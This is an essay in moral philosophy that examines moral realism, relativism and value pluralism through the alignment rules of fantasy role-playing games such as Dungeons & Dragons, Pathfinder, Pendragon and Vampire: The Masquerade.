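Some philosophers have turned this discomfort into a moral objection to realism. Hayward begins with a baseball fan who says that nothing matters if the Mets lose tonight. If the fan meant it, this would be appalling, because a baseball result is no reason to stop caring about other people. Hayward has the same reaction to Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who thinks that everything is permitted if God is dead, and to Derek Parfit, who claimed that nothing matters if naturalism is true. Non-natural facts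 have no effects, so if there were none, Hayward's partner would still have the same feelings and the same history with him. He would betray her if he decided that the absence of such facts meant he need not comfort her in distress.

Non-naturalists can answer that moral facts are necessary, so nobody will ever be in a world without them. Hayward doesn't think this helps. Unicorns are impossible too, at least given the laws of nature, but a person who would willingly torture one has a brutal character. He also points out that even if any moral facts would have to be necessary, this doesn't show that there are any. A non-naturalist might be wrong that moral facts exist and ought to have a decent plan for that case.

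Erdur reaches a similar conclusion in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism* by asking what makes acts wrong. Suppose someone kills an attacker in self-defence, and an onlooker says this was permissible because it happened on a Tuesday. The verdict is right but the reason is ridiculous, so a moral view can be mistaken about why an act is right or wrong as well as about whether it is. Erdur reads realism as the view that genocide is wrong ultimately because an independent reality forbids it. She thinks this is a moral mistake, since genocide is wrong because of the suffering and loss it causes.

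Saying that the independent moral reality exists necessarily would not answer Erdur's objection. Two plus two necessarily equals four, but nobody thinks that is why genocide is wrong. Erdur also rejects anti-realism, at least the kind that traces all wrongness to human judgements, because people's disapproval of genocide is not the ultimate reason it is wrong either. She recommends that justification stop where the case is strongest, which for genocide is the suffering it causes.

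Erdur's account of why genocide is wrong is hard to dispute, but her argument works only if realism answers the same question. "Because" can introduce different kinds of explanation. A goal counts in football because the ball crossed the line, and also because the rules make crossing the line a goal. The two explanations are compatible. David Enoch, a prominent non-naturalist, answers Erdur in roughly this way, by separating what makes an act wrong from what explains why such things make acts wrong. Erdur doubts that an account of what all wrong acts have in common could be morally neutral. The reply has other critics. Van Doorn, in *A Tension in Some Non-Naturalistic Explanations of Moral Truths*, discusses whether non-naturalists can avoid concluding that some acts are wrong because of a peculiar addition to what exists.

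Hayward's objection needs a different answer, since he accepts that his partner's distress gives him a reason to comfort her. He objects to what would make a non-naturalist stop counting it as a reason. Enoch agrees that non-naturalists believe the sentence "if there are no non-natural properties, no action is wrong", but he denies that they would have to conclude that no action is wrong if they came to think there were no such properties. He compares this to the sentence "if I have no brain, I have no thoughts". Most people believe it because they believe that every thinking creature has a brain. But a woman whose scan showed an empty skull would give up that general belief rather than conclude that she had no thoughts. Philosophers call this kind of belief "junk knowledge" because a person can know that the conditional is true but cannot use it to learn anything new.

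This seems a good defence of non-naturalists' characters. They can be more certain that torture is wrong than of any theory about it, and give up the theory if the two conflict. Enoch also observes that someone who loses their faith in Judaism may sensibly regret never having eaten shrimp, but that it would be grotesque for someone who gave up moral realism to regret the cruel things they had not done.

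Hayward anticipates the defence and asks what non-naturalists would then be relying on. He sees little reason to have accepted non-naturalism in the first place if another account of morality could replace it when it failed. Enoch can say that the theory explains moral truths without being anyone's reason for believing them. That would answer Hayward's objection, but the non-natural property would then have very little influence on what people do.

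The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the alternative with a robot told to rank possible worlds by the instructions in an envelope, which is supposed to be in a platinum chest buried inside Mount Everest. The robot is built to care only about what is in the envelope, so it has no other values to fall back on as evidence mounts that the chest is not there. It keeps looking, and eventually seeks funding to find out whether platinum chests might be hidden in extra dimensions.

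Carlsmith doubts that he is like the robot. He imagines being certain that there are no non-natural facts, and then finding a deer with its leg caught in barbed wire. He and a friend can see that it is in pain and wants to be free, and they free it. He doesn't think they would need a further fact to decide what to do. He grants that some people might need one, and that his thought experiment does not refute non-naturalism.

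Carlsmith's example is persuasive against his target, the assumption that deliberation would collapse without non-natural facts. An error theorist could still object that it shows only what he would want to do, not that he would have a reason to do it. The example also applies to *Detect Evil*. A paladin who found a goblin in a trap and waited for the cleric's reading before deciding whether its pain mattered would be uncomfortably like the robot.

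### Good and good*

Even if moral words pick out objective properties with as much authority as any could have, there may be more than one set of such properties. Matti Eklund imagines a people like those of Moral Twin Earth, who use "good*" to guide their lives as we use "good" but apply it to different things. If both words pick out real properties, someone who knows both languages has to decide which to live by.

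She can't settle this by asking which she ought to follow. If the other people also have a word "ought*", then perhaps she ought to do what is good and ought* to do what is good*. Asking whether "ought" or "ought*" is really authoritative raises the same problem, because "authoritative" may have a starred counterpart too.

The priests of two game worlds, Harrow and Senn, disagreed about the knight who broke her oath to save a village. If a cleric cast both worlds' versions of *Detect Evil* on her, Senn's would show an aura and Harrow's would show nothing. A third spell that detected which of the two properties was authoritative would only add another property.

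One response is to deny that such rivals are possible. Perhaps any word people use to settle what to do refers to the same property because of that use, whatever they apply it to. "Good" and "good*" would then mean the same, and at least one of the two peoples would be misapplying its word. Eklund takes this idea seriously, and many realists would welcome it because it turns Moral Twin Earth into an ordinary disagreement. But it is hard to see how using a word to make decisions could be enough to select one property from all those available.

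Timothy Williamson has suggested that two such groups could disagree about whose distinction is more natural, meaning that it better follows real divisions in the world. "Green" follows such a division better than an invented word that means "green before Tuesday and blue afterwards". In *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual*, Justin Clarke-Doane discusses this proposal and compares the two groups to scientists who treat different terms as basic. He points out that on Williamson's view "properties are cheap", so picking one out does not make a word special. The important thing in an inquiry is to find the truth in a language with natural terms.

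That makes sense for inquiry, but the cleric has to decide whether to help the knight or arrest her. Electric charge is about as natural as a property can be, and nobody ought to pursue it for that reason. If Senn's concept were slightly more natural than Harrow's, that would be a strange reason to condemn the knight for saving a village. Clarke-Doane himself has argued elsewhere that a person could know all the facts of this kind and still have to decide what to do. The cleric's decision need not be arbitrary, because she can weigh the villagers' lives and the lord's trust, as she would have done before she learned either spell.

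### Do the gods settle it?

The thief may reply that in a fantasy world the authority comes from the gods, who created the moral order and send souls where they belong. Plato examined this kind of answer in the *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro, who is sure that piety requires him to prosecute his own father for murder, tells Socrates that the pious is what the gods love. Socrates points out that the gods disagree, so the same act could be both pious and impious. When Euthyphro changes his answer to what *all* the gods love, Socrates asks whether they love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

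Dungeons & Dragons is designed so that its gods disagree. In the standard setting, Heironeous, the god of valour, lives on the lawful good plane of Mount Celestia, and Hextor, the god of tyranny, lives on Acheron, a plane of endless and pointless war. Their followers will get different orders about the captive. If the thief says that only the good gods count, he has to explain what makes them good. If they are good because they value mercy and justice, then people's reasons come from mercy and justice, and the gods can at best give well-informed advice about them. If "good" is only the name of their side, they have no more authority than Hextor.

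The religious philosopher Robert Adams tried to improve on Euthyphro's answer by proposing that an act is wrong if it goes against the commands of a *loving* God. A loving god would not command cruelty for its own sake, so cruelty could not become a duty at a god's whim. The proposal could suit a paladin, who serves a god she believes to be good. But her reason to obey would then depend largely on the god's love, and if her god ordered her to kill a helpless prisoner, she would have grounds to doubt that the god was loving. Hayward says that even if he came to believe in God, he would plan not to sacrifice Isaac on God's orders.

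Socrates's question also applies to the planes. The sixteen Outer Planes correspond to alignments, and the souls of the dead go to the plane that matches their own. A tyrant's soul may go to the Nine Hells because he is evil, in which case his destination is strong evidence that he is evil, but he would have been evil without it. Or he may be evil because his soul is going there. Then a universe that sent nurses to the Nine Hells would make nurses evil, which is hardly more plausible than a rulebook making them evil.

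Settings also differ in how they arrange the afterlife. The third-edition Forgotten Realms, one of the game's most popular worlds, had twenty-six Outer Planes, organised mainly by faith rather than alignment. Two equally kind people who worshipped different gods could therefore end up on different planes without this implying that either was wicked.

An unpleasant afterlife gives people a reason to avoid being Evil, just as a robber's gun gives a shopkeeper a reason to open the till. But that reason is self-interest, so it doesn't give anyone else a reason to kill an Evil creature. If anything, the afterlife is a reason not to kill the creature, because death would send its soul there before it had a chance to change.

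### Casting the spell on the captive

The cleric casts *Detect Evil* on the goblin. An ordinary goblin has only one Hit Die, so after three rounds she reports a faint aura. An Evil innkeeper who waters down the beer would have the same aura.

The result is still useful. Not every third-edition goblin is Evil, so the party could not be sure about this one before the spell. They have now learned that it probably has few scruples about hurting people, which is a good reason to keep its hands tied and not leave it alone with the sleeping wizard. The reason is what the goblin might do, and the aura is evidence of that. The party would have the same reason if a trustworthy villager had warned them about its temper.

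Whether the aura also supports killing the goblin depends on how likely the goblin is to hurt someone, how badly, and whether the party can prevent the harm another way. The paladin can ask these questions without settling whether evil is an objective property. The thief says the paladin is complicating a simple matter, since the goblin is Evil and people ought to destroy Evil wherever they find it.

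She could ask him what he would have said if the spell had detected nothing. Suppose the goblin had no aura, but the party then found the bodies of three villagers behind the camp and the goblin admitted killing them for their boots. He would not untie it just because the cleric had detected no Evil.

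## What can the category do if morality is relative to a culture or a person?

If moral relativism is right, the same killing can be evil by one standard and not by another. A game can still have a category of Evil, but its rules have to specify whose standard counts, as several published games do.

### A drought and a sacrifice

Suppose a druid, a priest of nature, lives among a people who sacrifice a captive whenever the spring rains fail. This year they fail, so he kills a prisoner of war. His people approve, and he thinks he has done his duty. A paladin from a distant kingdom then arrives and calls the killing evil.

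Moral disagreement does not show that morality is relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes descriptive relativism, the observation that societies disagree deeply about morality, from metaethical relativism, the thesis that the truth or justification of moral judgments depends on a group's traditions, convictions or practices.

People can follow different customs while agreeing on basic principles. Harman (1978), in *What is Moral Relativism?*, points out that a driver ought to keep left in England and right in France, but both duties follow from the principle that people should drive on the side that law and custom designate. The druid and the paladin may also share a principle. If both think it right to kill one person when nothing else will save a village, they disagree only about whether blood brings rain, which weather records might settle.

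Relativists reply that not every dispute is like this. One of their examples, which Wong (1998) gives in *Descriptive relativism*, is whether it is right to sacrifice an innocent person for the sake of a hundred others. Suppose the sacrifice really brings rain, as it might in a world with magic, and the paladin knows this but still calls it evil. A realist will say that either she or the druid has made a moral mistake, while a relativist will say that perhaps neither has.

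### Evil by standard *S*

Harman compares "wrong" with "tall". George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall apart from any comparison. In the same way, Harman thinks, the judgment that an act is wrong is incomplete until someone supplies a set of moral demands. Applied to a game, this changes the form of the category. "*x* is evil" looks like a statement about one thing:

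Evil(*x*)

A relativist treats it as a relation between a thing and a standard:

Evil(*x*, *S*)

The sacrifice is evil by the standard of the paladin's kingdom but not by that of the druid's village. A realist can accept both statements, since they are only about what each standard implies. The relativist adds that there is no further fact, independent of any standard *S*, about whether the sacrifice is evil.

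Relativists disagree about whose standard determines whether an act is evil. Agent relativists use the standard of the person who acts, so if the druid's code permits the sacrifice, the paladin is mistaken to call it evil. Appraiser relativists, who are more common, use the standard of the person who judges. On their view, the paladin and a villager are both right when she calls the sacrifice evil and he says it isn't, because they judge it by different standards.

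This raises the same problem as Moral Twin Earth. If the paladin means "evil by my kingdom's code" and the villager means "not evil by ours", they have nothing to argue about. Harman answers that relativists who call an act wrong without naming a code presuppose that everyone involved accepts the same one, and that they should stop talking that way when they discover otherwise. This allows two villagers to argue with each other, but not the paladin and the villager at the stone circle. Other relativists say that the paladin and the villager are discussing a single claim whose truth varies with the standard. Then they do contradict each other, but if neither has made a mistake, it is hard to see why either should try to persuade the other.

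Harman also thinks it is a misuse of language to judge people by a morality they do not accept. He holds that a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it because of ignorance, bad reasoning or some mental defect such as irrationality. He suspects that some professional criminals are perfectly rational and well informed and have no qualms about killing for gain. If so, the demand not to kill does not apply to them. In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, Harman describes asking students about invulnerable Martians who care nothing for human beings and have no reason not to harm them. Some students answer that it would not be wrong for the Martians to harm people.

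A devil is much like one of these Martians. If Harman is right, the paladin should not tell the devil that it morally ought to release its prisoners. She can still fight it, and arguably she can still call it evil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman's argument concerns "inner" judgments, which say what a person ought to do and imply that the person has motivating reasons to do it. Calling the devil evil does not obviously imply that it has such reasons.

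The druid's case is different if he would stop killing captives once he learned that the rain comes anyway. Then only ignorance keeps him from accepting the demand not to kill them, so on Harman's view the demand already applies to him. The paladin's best argument would be that the killings don't bring the rain.

### Four verdicts and one sword

Now suppose the paladin attacks the druid with a holy sword, and the referee will count the druid as evil if his sacrifices are evil. Under the original rules of Pathfinder, a fantasy game that grew out of the third edition of Dungeons & Dragons, a holy weapon deals an extra 2d6 damage (the total of two six-sided dice, seven points on average) to any creature of evil alignment. The Crazy GM's *Holy* reproduces this rule.

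| Whose standard | What it implies about the sacrifice | Is the druid evil? | Extra damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The druid's own | A priest must give a life when the rains fail | No | None |
| The local society's | A captive's death is a fair price for the harvest | No | None |
| The observer's (the paladin's) | Nobody may kill a helpless prisoner | Yes | 2d6 |
| The rain god's | Offerings must be grain, never human blood | Yes | 2d6 |

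In the last row, the villagers have misunderstood their god.

All four verdicts can be correct by their own standards, but the druid can't lose seven points of health by the paladin's standard and none by his village's. The rule that a holy weapon harms evil characters therefore has no single result until the rules specify which standard applies.

Each choice has problems. A rule that judged everyone by their own code would give fanatics an advantage over people with doubts. The druid's code agrees with his society's in the table, but suppose he has come to believe that only volunteers may be sacrificed, and he kills the captive because the elders insist. He has now done evil by his own code, so the sword burns him. A second druid who has never doubted the rite could perform it without being burned.

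Using the society's standard avoids this, but the druid may belong to a village, to an order of druids that spans several countries, and to a kingdom that has outlawed human sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that there is any objective way to determine which groups moral truth is relative to. It is also unclear whose views set the village's standard, since the captive was not consulted. And the villagers can be wrong about their own code. If its most basic rule is that nobody should die needlessly, and the rain would have come anyway, the killing violates their code even though all of them approve of it.

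If the observer's standard counts, the sword does extra harm to anyone its wielder condemns. It would do the druid no extra harm in a villager's hands, and it would be most useful to the warrior who condemns the most people. A god's standard gives more consistent results, as long as the rules specify which god.

Naming any one standard restores a fixed category. The designer might choose the law of the paladin's kingdom as it stood on the first day of the campaign. If that law is *S*₀, the relation becomes a property again:

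*x* is Evil if and only if Evil(*x*, *S*₀)

The referee can now get a case wrong, just as someone grading Mackie's apples can. Kagan observes in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that relativism about societies works this way in general. Once the relevant code is settled, anyone who denies what that code permits is "simply mistaken". But choosing *S*₀ does not make the kingdom's law objectively correct. The villagers can agree that the druid is Evil in this sense and complain only that foreigners wrote the definition. Gygax can be read as asking for *S* when he says that judging good and evil needs a "frame of reference".

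Relativism does not require the paladin to leave the druid alone, either. In *Moral relativism*, Wong (1998) uses "normative relativism" for the doctrine that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have a different morality. Most philosophers deny that this follows from metaethical relativism. The paladin's own code may require her to rescue the next captive, and a duty of tolerance that bound everyone would be the kind of universal demand that relativists usually reject.

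### Limits on which moralities are adequate

A relativist does not have to accept every code that some group has adopted. David Wong defends pluralistic relativism, the view that more than one morality is true but many possible moralities are inadequate. He thinks morality exists to promote cooperation and help individuals flourish. Since people are partly self-interested and cannot live together without cooperating, any adequate morality will require them to return good for good. It must also leave room for personal relationships, such as family ties, because people need these to develop an identity and the ability to act effectively.

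According to a review of Wong's 2006 book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, these limits make it likely that moralities will have a lot in common, but they are too broad to establish a single true morality. For example, two societies may both value individual rights and the general welfare but rank them differently. Wong thinks his theory explains "moral ambivalence", which we experience when we disagree with someone, see that she is still reasonable, and become less confident that we alone are right.

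The druid's code may well satisfy the demand to return good for good, at least among the villagers. Wong's limits would exclude a code that let them kill one another at will, since they could hardly cooperate under it. It is harder to say whether the limits exclude killing captives. An enemy soldier has done the village no good that it could return, but sacrificing prisoners makes peace with the neighbours less likely. If the limits exclude the sacrifice, the druid's society is wrong about it even though moral truth is partly relative. If not, both codes may be adequate, and the referee still needs a named standard before the sword can deal damage.

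Philippa Foot reached a similar position starting from objectivism. She thought that human nature and the concept of morality establish some objective moral truths, including that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong. But she did not think they resolve every disagreement, and where they don't, a judgment may be true by one society's standards and false by another's. A designer who followed Foot could make genocide Evil everywhere in the game's world and let other acts be Evil in some regions but not in others.

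### The quarrel in *Dragon*

Players arguing about relativism in *Dragon* had already brought up the Nazis. In issue 36, which Land of Nod's *Dragon by Dragon* dates to April 1980, the writer Larry DiTillio discussed sex and drugs in Dungeons & Dragons. One of his players had asked whether a sexual encounter violated his paladin's alignment, and the paladin's powers depended on the answer. Bachmann reports in *The problem of morality in fantasy* that DiTillio told the player that "if he considered sex evil it was", though DiTillio himself thought it was not.

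In an article in issue 39, later that year, Douglas Bachmann asked whether it would be morally acceptable for Hitler to kill six million Jews if Hitler felt it was right. He called this sort of relativism "untenable" and suspected that people accept it because they have not thought enough about it or want to avoid a moral claim on them.

The objection succeeds against DiTillio's ruling. If thinking an act evil makes it evil, a paladin with no scruples can do anything without doing evil. Harman, a relativist, also finds it implausible that an act is wrong whenever someone thinks it is. He doubts that this view is even a form of relativism, since it seems to be a moral principle meant for everyone.

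Part of the ruling is defensible, however. A paladin who believes an act is evil and does it anyway has shown he is willing to do evil, and a realist can hold that against him. But it does not follow that an act he considers innocent is innocent. The ruling also uses "he" for both the paladin and the person playing him, although a shy player's discomfort about sex is poor evidence of what the paladin has vowed.

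The objection has less force against an appraiser relativist, who can condemn the Holocaust by her own standard rather than Hitler's. She denies only that it was evil apart from any standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that relativists may accuse their critics of begging the question. The critics can reply that we have more reason to believe that the Holocaust was objectively wrong than to accept any argument for relativism. That reply is weaker if people are certain only that the Holocaust was wrong. Nearly everyone is certain of that, but fewer people have a firm opinion about whether its wrongness is relative to a standard.

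The relativist still cannot say that Hitler violated a standard that applied to him whatever he accepted. On Harman's theory, the demand not to kill did apply to any Nazi who rejected it only out of ignorance. Some may have done so, since the Nazis believed many falsehoods about Jews. But the demand would not apply to a Nazi who knew the facts and did not care. Foot's position does apply it to him, but it requires accepting some objective moral truths.

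Bachmann's alternative was a "morality of being". He thought fantasy is about an ordinary person who becomes a hero, a pattern he took from Joseph Campbell's *The Hero with a Thousand Faces*, in which the hero leaves home, survives a series of tests and returns with something that restores the world. In this morality, whatever helps the hero grow towards nobility is good, and whatever makes him regress is evil. Bachmann thought the player was really asking whether paladins do such things, while DiTillio had answered a question about right and wrong. He wanted games to reward characters for growing in nobility as well as power. He also thought this morality needs a world whose fate depends on the hero, and that in a dungeon unconnected to such a world everything would be "truly relative".

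This is useful advice for someone playing a paladin, since a holy knight's calling may rule out things that are harmless for a thief. But Bachmann's own objection still applies, because fanatics also believe they have a heroic task and that the world will perish if they fail. To exclude them, he would have to explain what makes a person's growth noble, and the pattern of the quest does not explain that.

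Karl Horak replied to both men in *What is gaming's role in life?*, in issue 48 (spring 1981). He rejected both the morality of being and DiTillio's relativism, and held that it is the referee's prerogative to "structure the morality of his world". He imagined a world where gratuitous sex is good but illegal without certain social rituals. A paladin from that world who skipped the rituals would jeopardise his standing with Law rather than Good, but he would still lose his status as a paladin.

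Horak's proposal works as a game rule because it names a standard. Under it, DiTillio could have decided what his world's paladins may do and told the player beforehand. But the proposal does not answer the question about Hitler. A referee who classed genocide as Good would have fixed the category without making genocide right, and the players would probably reject the verdict even within the story. Horak may not have wanted to go that far. Near the end of his article, he approvingly quotes the thought that, however confusing good and evil become, "it still matters absolutely that one choose the good".

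### Virtues by religion, sins by Path

Some games specify in their rules whose moral standard applies. In Pendragon, a game about King Arthur's knights, each character has thirteen pairs of opposed traits, such as Merciful and Cruel, and the two scores in each pair add up to 20. *Traits & Passions*, from the game's publisher, Chaosium, describes the pairs as a contest between virtue and vice "as defined by the people of Arthur's Britain".

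The game has several lists of virtues because the people of Arthur's Britain do not all agree on what is virtuous. *Chivalric Roleplaying in Arthur's Britain* names seven chivalric virtues: Energetic, Generous, Forgiving, Just, Modest, Temperate and Valorous. A knight whose scores in these total more than 80 gets a bonus to Chivalry rolls. The Christian virtues are Chaste, Forgiving, Merciful, Modest and Temperate, and a Christian with at least 16 in one or more of them gets a religious bonus.

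Consider a Christian knight with these scores:

| Trait | Score | Chivalric virtue? | Christian virtue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energetic | 14 | Yes | No |
| Generous | 13 | Yes | No |
| Forgiving | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Just | 12 | Yes | No |
| Modest | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Temperate | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Valorous | 16 | Yes | No |
| Merciful | 12 | No | Yes |
| Chaste | 4 | No | Yes |

His chivalric total is 85, so he gets the chivalric bonus, but no Christian virtue reaches 16, so he gets no religious bonus. Nothing in the rules determines whether he is a good man overall. His scores are the same for every observer, and the standard affects only which ones count as virtues.

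Players can also add standards without having to decide which religion is right about virtue. In *Help me make "Roman Pagans"*, a forum thread from 2013, one player drafted a list for Stoics (Just, Pious, Prudent, Temperate and Valorous) and another for Cynics (Chaste, Generous, Honest, Modest and Temperate), each with its own bonus. A contributor to another thread, *Roman pagan religious traits*, began with the four traditional Roman virtues and needed a fifth "for the game". One consideration in choosing it was game balance, since a knight could collect both bonuses too easily if the list overlapped too much with chivalry.

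In Vampire: The Masquerade, the players' characters are vampires who struggle to control an inner Beast. Most follow a human morality, and a Humanity score from 1 to 10 measures how well they are doing. A minority follow a Path of Enlightenment instead. According to Chicago by Night's *Paths of Enlightenment*, Paths work like Humanity, but with different sins. Each has a Hierarchy of Sins, and a vampire who commits one must roll to see whether the score falls. Chicago by Night's *Path of Enlightenment Rankings* lists breaking a sworn oath and showing cowardice before enemies among the sins on the Path of Honorable Accord. One World by Night's *Custom Path of Enlightenment*, written by players, traces its code to a druid and makes it a sin not to hunt when hungry.

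The game therefore uses the agent's standard, and it partly answers the worry that people will choose whichever code suits their conduct. A vampire can leave Humanity for a Path only once its Humanity has fallen to 3 or below, so a character cannot switch just before a murder to excuse it. Paths also face a limit like Wong's. A vampire with no morality becomes a mindless killer, so every Path has to help its followers live with the Beast. This limit is much weaker than Wong's, because a code can keep one vampire sane without helping anyone to cooperate.

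The rules treat the Paths equally, but some Paths are more useful than others. Chicago by Night ranks them in tiers, and praises a Humanity of 7 or 8 for combining self-control and close relationships with mortals. The ranking measures how well each code helps a vampire function, not how morally good it is.

### Pathfinder after alignment

In 2023 Paizo, the publisher of Pathfinder, began publishing a revision of the rules without alignment, partly for legal reasons. Bell of Lost Souls' *Pathfinder Remaster Changes* (2023) reported that the revision would respond to players' comments and remove the remaining material connected with the Open Game License, under which Pathfinder had used rules from Dungeons & Dragons.

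Characters now have edicts, the acts their personal code encourages, and anathema, the acts it forbids. Archives of Nethys' *Edicts and Anathema* gives as examples keeping detailed records of every dungeon and never refusing to help a friend in need. For most characters these are optional, and a player can change them as the character's beliefs develop. A cleric has to follow her god's edicts and anathema, and if she breaks them, she may lose some of her powers until she makes amends.

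Whole peoples have typical codes too. Paizo's *Fine-tuning Ancestries* says these show what matters to a people "beyond simple good or evil". Dwarves are encouraged to make beautiful and useful art and to hunt their people's enemies, and many consider it anathema to leave a promise unfulfilled. Players may adopt, alter or ignore these codes. The rules can treat a dwarf who breaks a promise as violating a common dwarven code without also classing him as evil.

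Naming a god's code as the standard doesn't always settle what the code implies, so applying it can still require moral judgment. The goddess Desna used to forbid her followers to "cause fear or despair". Corrections in Paizo's *Pathfinder FAQ* changed the ban to one on fostering despair or terror "in the innocent", so a referee has to decide who is innocent, much as under the third-edition definition of Evil. Another correction changed a ban on robbing tombs to a ban on taking from the dead "in bad faith".

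The revision kept one fixed pair of categories, holy and unholy. Some gods require or allow their most devoted followers to take one of these as a trait. According to the rules text on rpgua, the holy trait indicates devotion to altruism and to fighting unholy forces such as fiends, while the unholy trait indicates devotion to "victimizing others" and fighting celestial powers. A character can have at most one of the two traits.

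The rule for holy weapons changed to match. Archives of Nethys' *Holy* lists the extra damage as 1d4 against an ordinary target and 2d4 against an unholy one, or 2.5 and 5 points on average. To work out the extra damage the paladin's sword does to the druid, the referee now only has to check whether the druid has the unholy trait. If his god has not given it to him, he takes the smaller amount, whatever anyone thinks of the sacrifice.

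Players disagree about whether this amounts to relativism. In the comments on Paizo's *Player Core 2 Preview* (2024), one reader welcomed the change because holy and unholy now show only which side a character has joined in a cosmic war, so people in the game world can disagree about good and evil. Another thought the game still had a single definition of good and evil, "hiding behind the Holy/Unholy tags". A third said the two traits were the opinion of a group of alien beings, who could be wrong.

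The second reader is right that the traits have fixed moral content, since someone who has devoted himself to victimising others is evil by almost any standard. For organised play, Paizo's *Pathfinder 2e Remaster* also treats unholy as a replacement for evil. It bans unholy player characters and calls this the "spiritual successor" to an earlier ban on evil ones. But the new category is much narrower than the old one. A man who murders travellers for their money and serves no god is neither holy nor unholy, so a holy sword does him no extra harm.

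## What can the category do if there are many values that conflict?

After a designer decides whose standard counts, the values within that standard may still conflict, even if it is objectively correct. For example, an act can be merciful but break a promise. To place the act on a single scale from good to evil, someone has to combine the values into one result.

Value pluralists, who believe in several basic values, need not be relativists. Weinstock (1998) explains in *Moral pluralism* that they accept rational limits on what can count as a moral value, much as Wong limits which moralities count as adequate.

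### Pluralists who believe in moral facts

Isaiah Berlin, a philosopher and historian of ideas, defended pluralism by attacking the opposite view, which he called monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, monists believe that every genuine question has only one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers are compatible. Berlin thought mercy and justice can clash even when everyone understands them correctly. In his view, no value always takes priority, and there is no "common currency" for comparing values in the abstract. In a passage printed in The Great Ideas (2022), he recommends trade-offs, including "so much justice for so much compassion", to keep the worst from happening.

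Berlin called his view "objective pluralism" and contrasted it with relativism, which he compared to one person liking white coffee and another black. His use of "objective" is less clear, because he also described values as human creations. He may have meant only that it is a fact that people value liberty. Or he may have meant that human nature makes liberty good for them, which is closer to moral realism.

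W. D. Ross was both a pluralist and a realist. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), he listed duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, return favours, distribute happiness according to merit, benefit others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. He called these "prima facie" duties. Each counts for or against an act, and would determine what one should do if no other duty applied. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could help the victims of an accident instead. Ross thought she should help the victims, although the promise still counts. He also thought she should keep the promise if keeping it and breaking it would do equal good.

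Ross thought these principles were "just as much part of the fundamental nature of the universe" as the axioms of geometry. But he denied that anyone could deduce from them what to do when they conflict. He compared deciding what to do to judging a poem's overall beauty, which nobody deduces from its particular merits and defects. If Ross is right, a designer could know all the basic principles of morality and still be unable to turn them into a scale.

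### Adding up mercy and good faith

Suppose the party catches a young goblin that kept watch during a raid. The paladin has promised to bring the villagers any raider she catches, and they will probably hang this one. She considers two options, and the thief proposes a third.

- **A:** She lets the goblin go, then admits this to the villagers and offers to pay for their losses.
- **B:** She hands the goblin over but argues for a lighter sentence.
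- **C:** The thief promises the goblin its freedom if it reveals where the loot is, then tortures it to death for fun.

The referee scores each act from 0 to 3 on mercy and on keeping faith. A gets 3 for mercy and 1 for faith, B gets 1 and 3, and C gets 0 for both. To produce a single total, the referee gives mercy a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and gives faith the remaining 1 − *w*:

*A* = 3*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 2*w*

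*B* = *w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 − 2*w*

*C* = 0

| Weight on mercy (*w*) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

B is ahead when *w* is below 0.5, and A is ahead when it is above. C comes last at every weight.

Two referees could agree on every score, do the sums correctly and still disagree about what the paladin should do, because they chose different weights. Ross would reject any fixed weight. New World Encyclopedia's *W.D. Ross* quotes his view that "no general rules" can establish how strict these duties are relative to one another. In his example of the accident, relieving distress should get nearly all the weight, but a more serious promise would change the weights.

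A monist can answer that there is a correct way to weigh mercy against good faith, because both matter only as far as they contribute to something else, such as well-being. Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker objected that people can reasonably regret what they gave up even when they chose correctly. Someone who takes ten coins instead of five has no reason to miss the five. But if the paladin rightly spares the goblin, she may still regret breaking her promise, because mercy does not replace what the villagers lost.

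According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), Thomas Hurka replied that monists can regret such losses too. Someone who gives ten units of pleasure to one person rather than five to another has reason to regret that the second person gets none. The entry answers that this is not a *moral* loss for a monist who thinks that only the total matters morally. Hurka's reply still seems enough to explain why people feel regret, so regret alone does not refute monism, though the reply doesn't help the monist find *w*.

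Williams also rejected as "utterly baseless" the assumption that people need a common measure to weigh two considerations against each other. A town council can weigh a bridge's beauty against its cost without putting a price on the beauty. In the same way, a referee can decide that the paladin should spare the goblin without calculating anything. Pluralists often call this ability practical wisdom, though they have found it hard to explain how it works. A referee who relies on it judges the case directly, and any number on the scale would only record that judgment afterwards.

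### Neither better, worse nor equal

The formula also treats A and B as exactly equal when *w* is 0.5. Suppose the paladin gives the goblin a loaf of bread as she releases it, which raises the mercy score from 3 to 3.1 and the total to 2.05. Releasing the goblin now beats handing it over. But it would be strange if a loaf of bread could settle whether to break a promise to a village. If it can't, A and B were not equally good.

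In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) develops this kind of argument with a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. Someone may find that neither tastes better than the other. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the original, but still not better than the coffee. Chang chose an example about taste because it is hard to claim that the drinker is mistaken about what tastes better to her.

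Chang thinks it is too quick to conclude, as many philosophers would, that the two drinks are incomparable. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they do not seem equally creative, but Mozart was certainly more creative than a very bad sculptor. She imagines a series of sculptors running from the bad one to Michelangelo, each differing slightly from the next in a single respect. Such a small difference seems unlikely to turn a pair that can be compared into a pair that can't. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and she calls them "on a par".

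Her critics have other explanations. Perhaps one option is better and we can't tell which, or perhaps "better" is vague, like "bald". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* also mentions Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl among those who think our concepts or language rule out such cases. Vagueness seems the simpler explanation, since everyone already accepts that some words are vague, but it would not give the designer an exact score.

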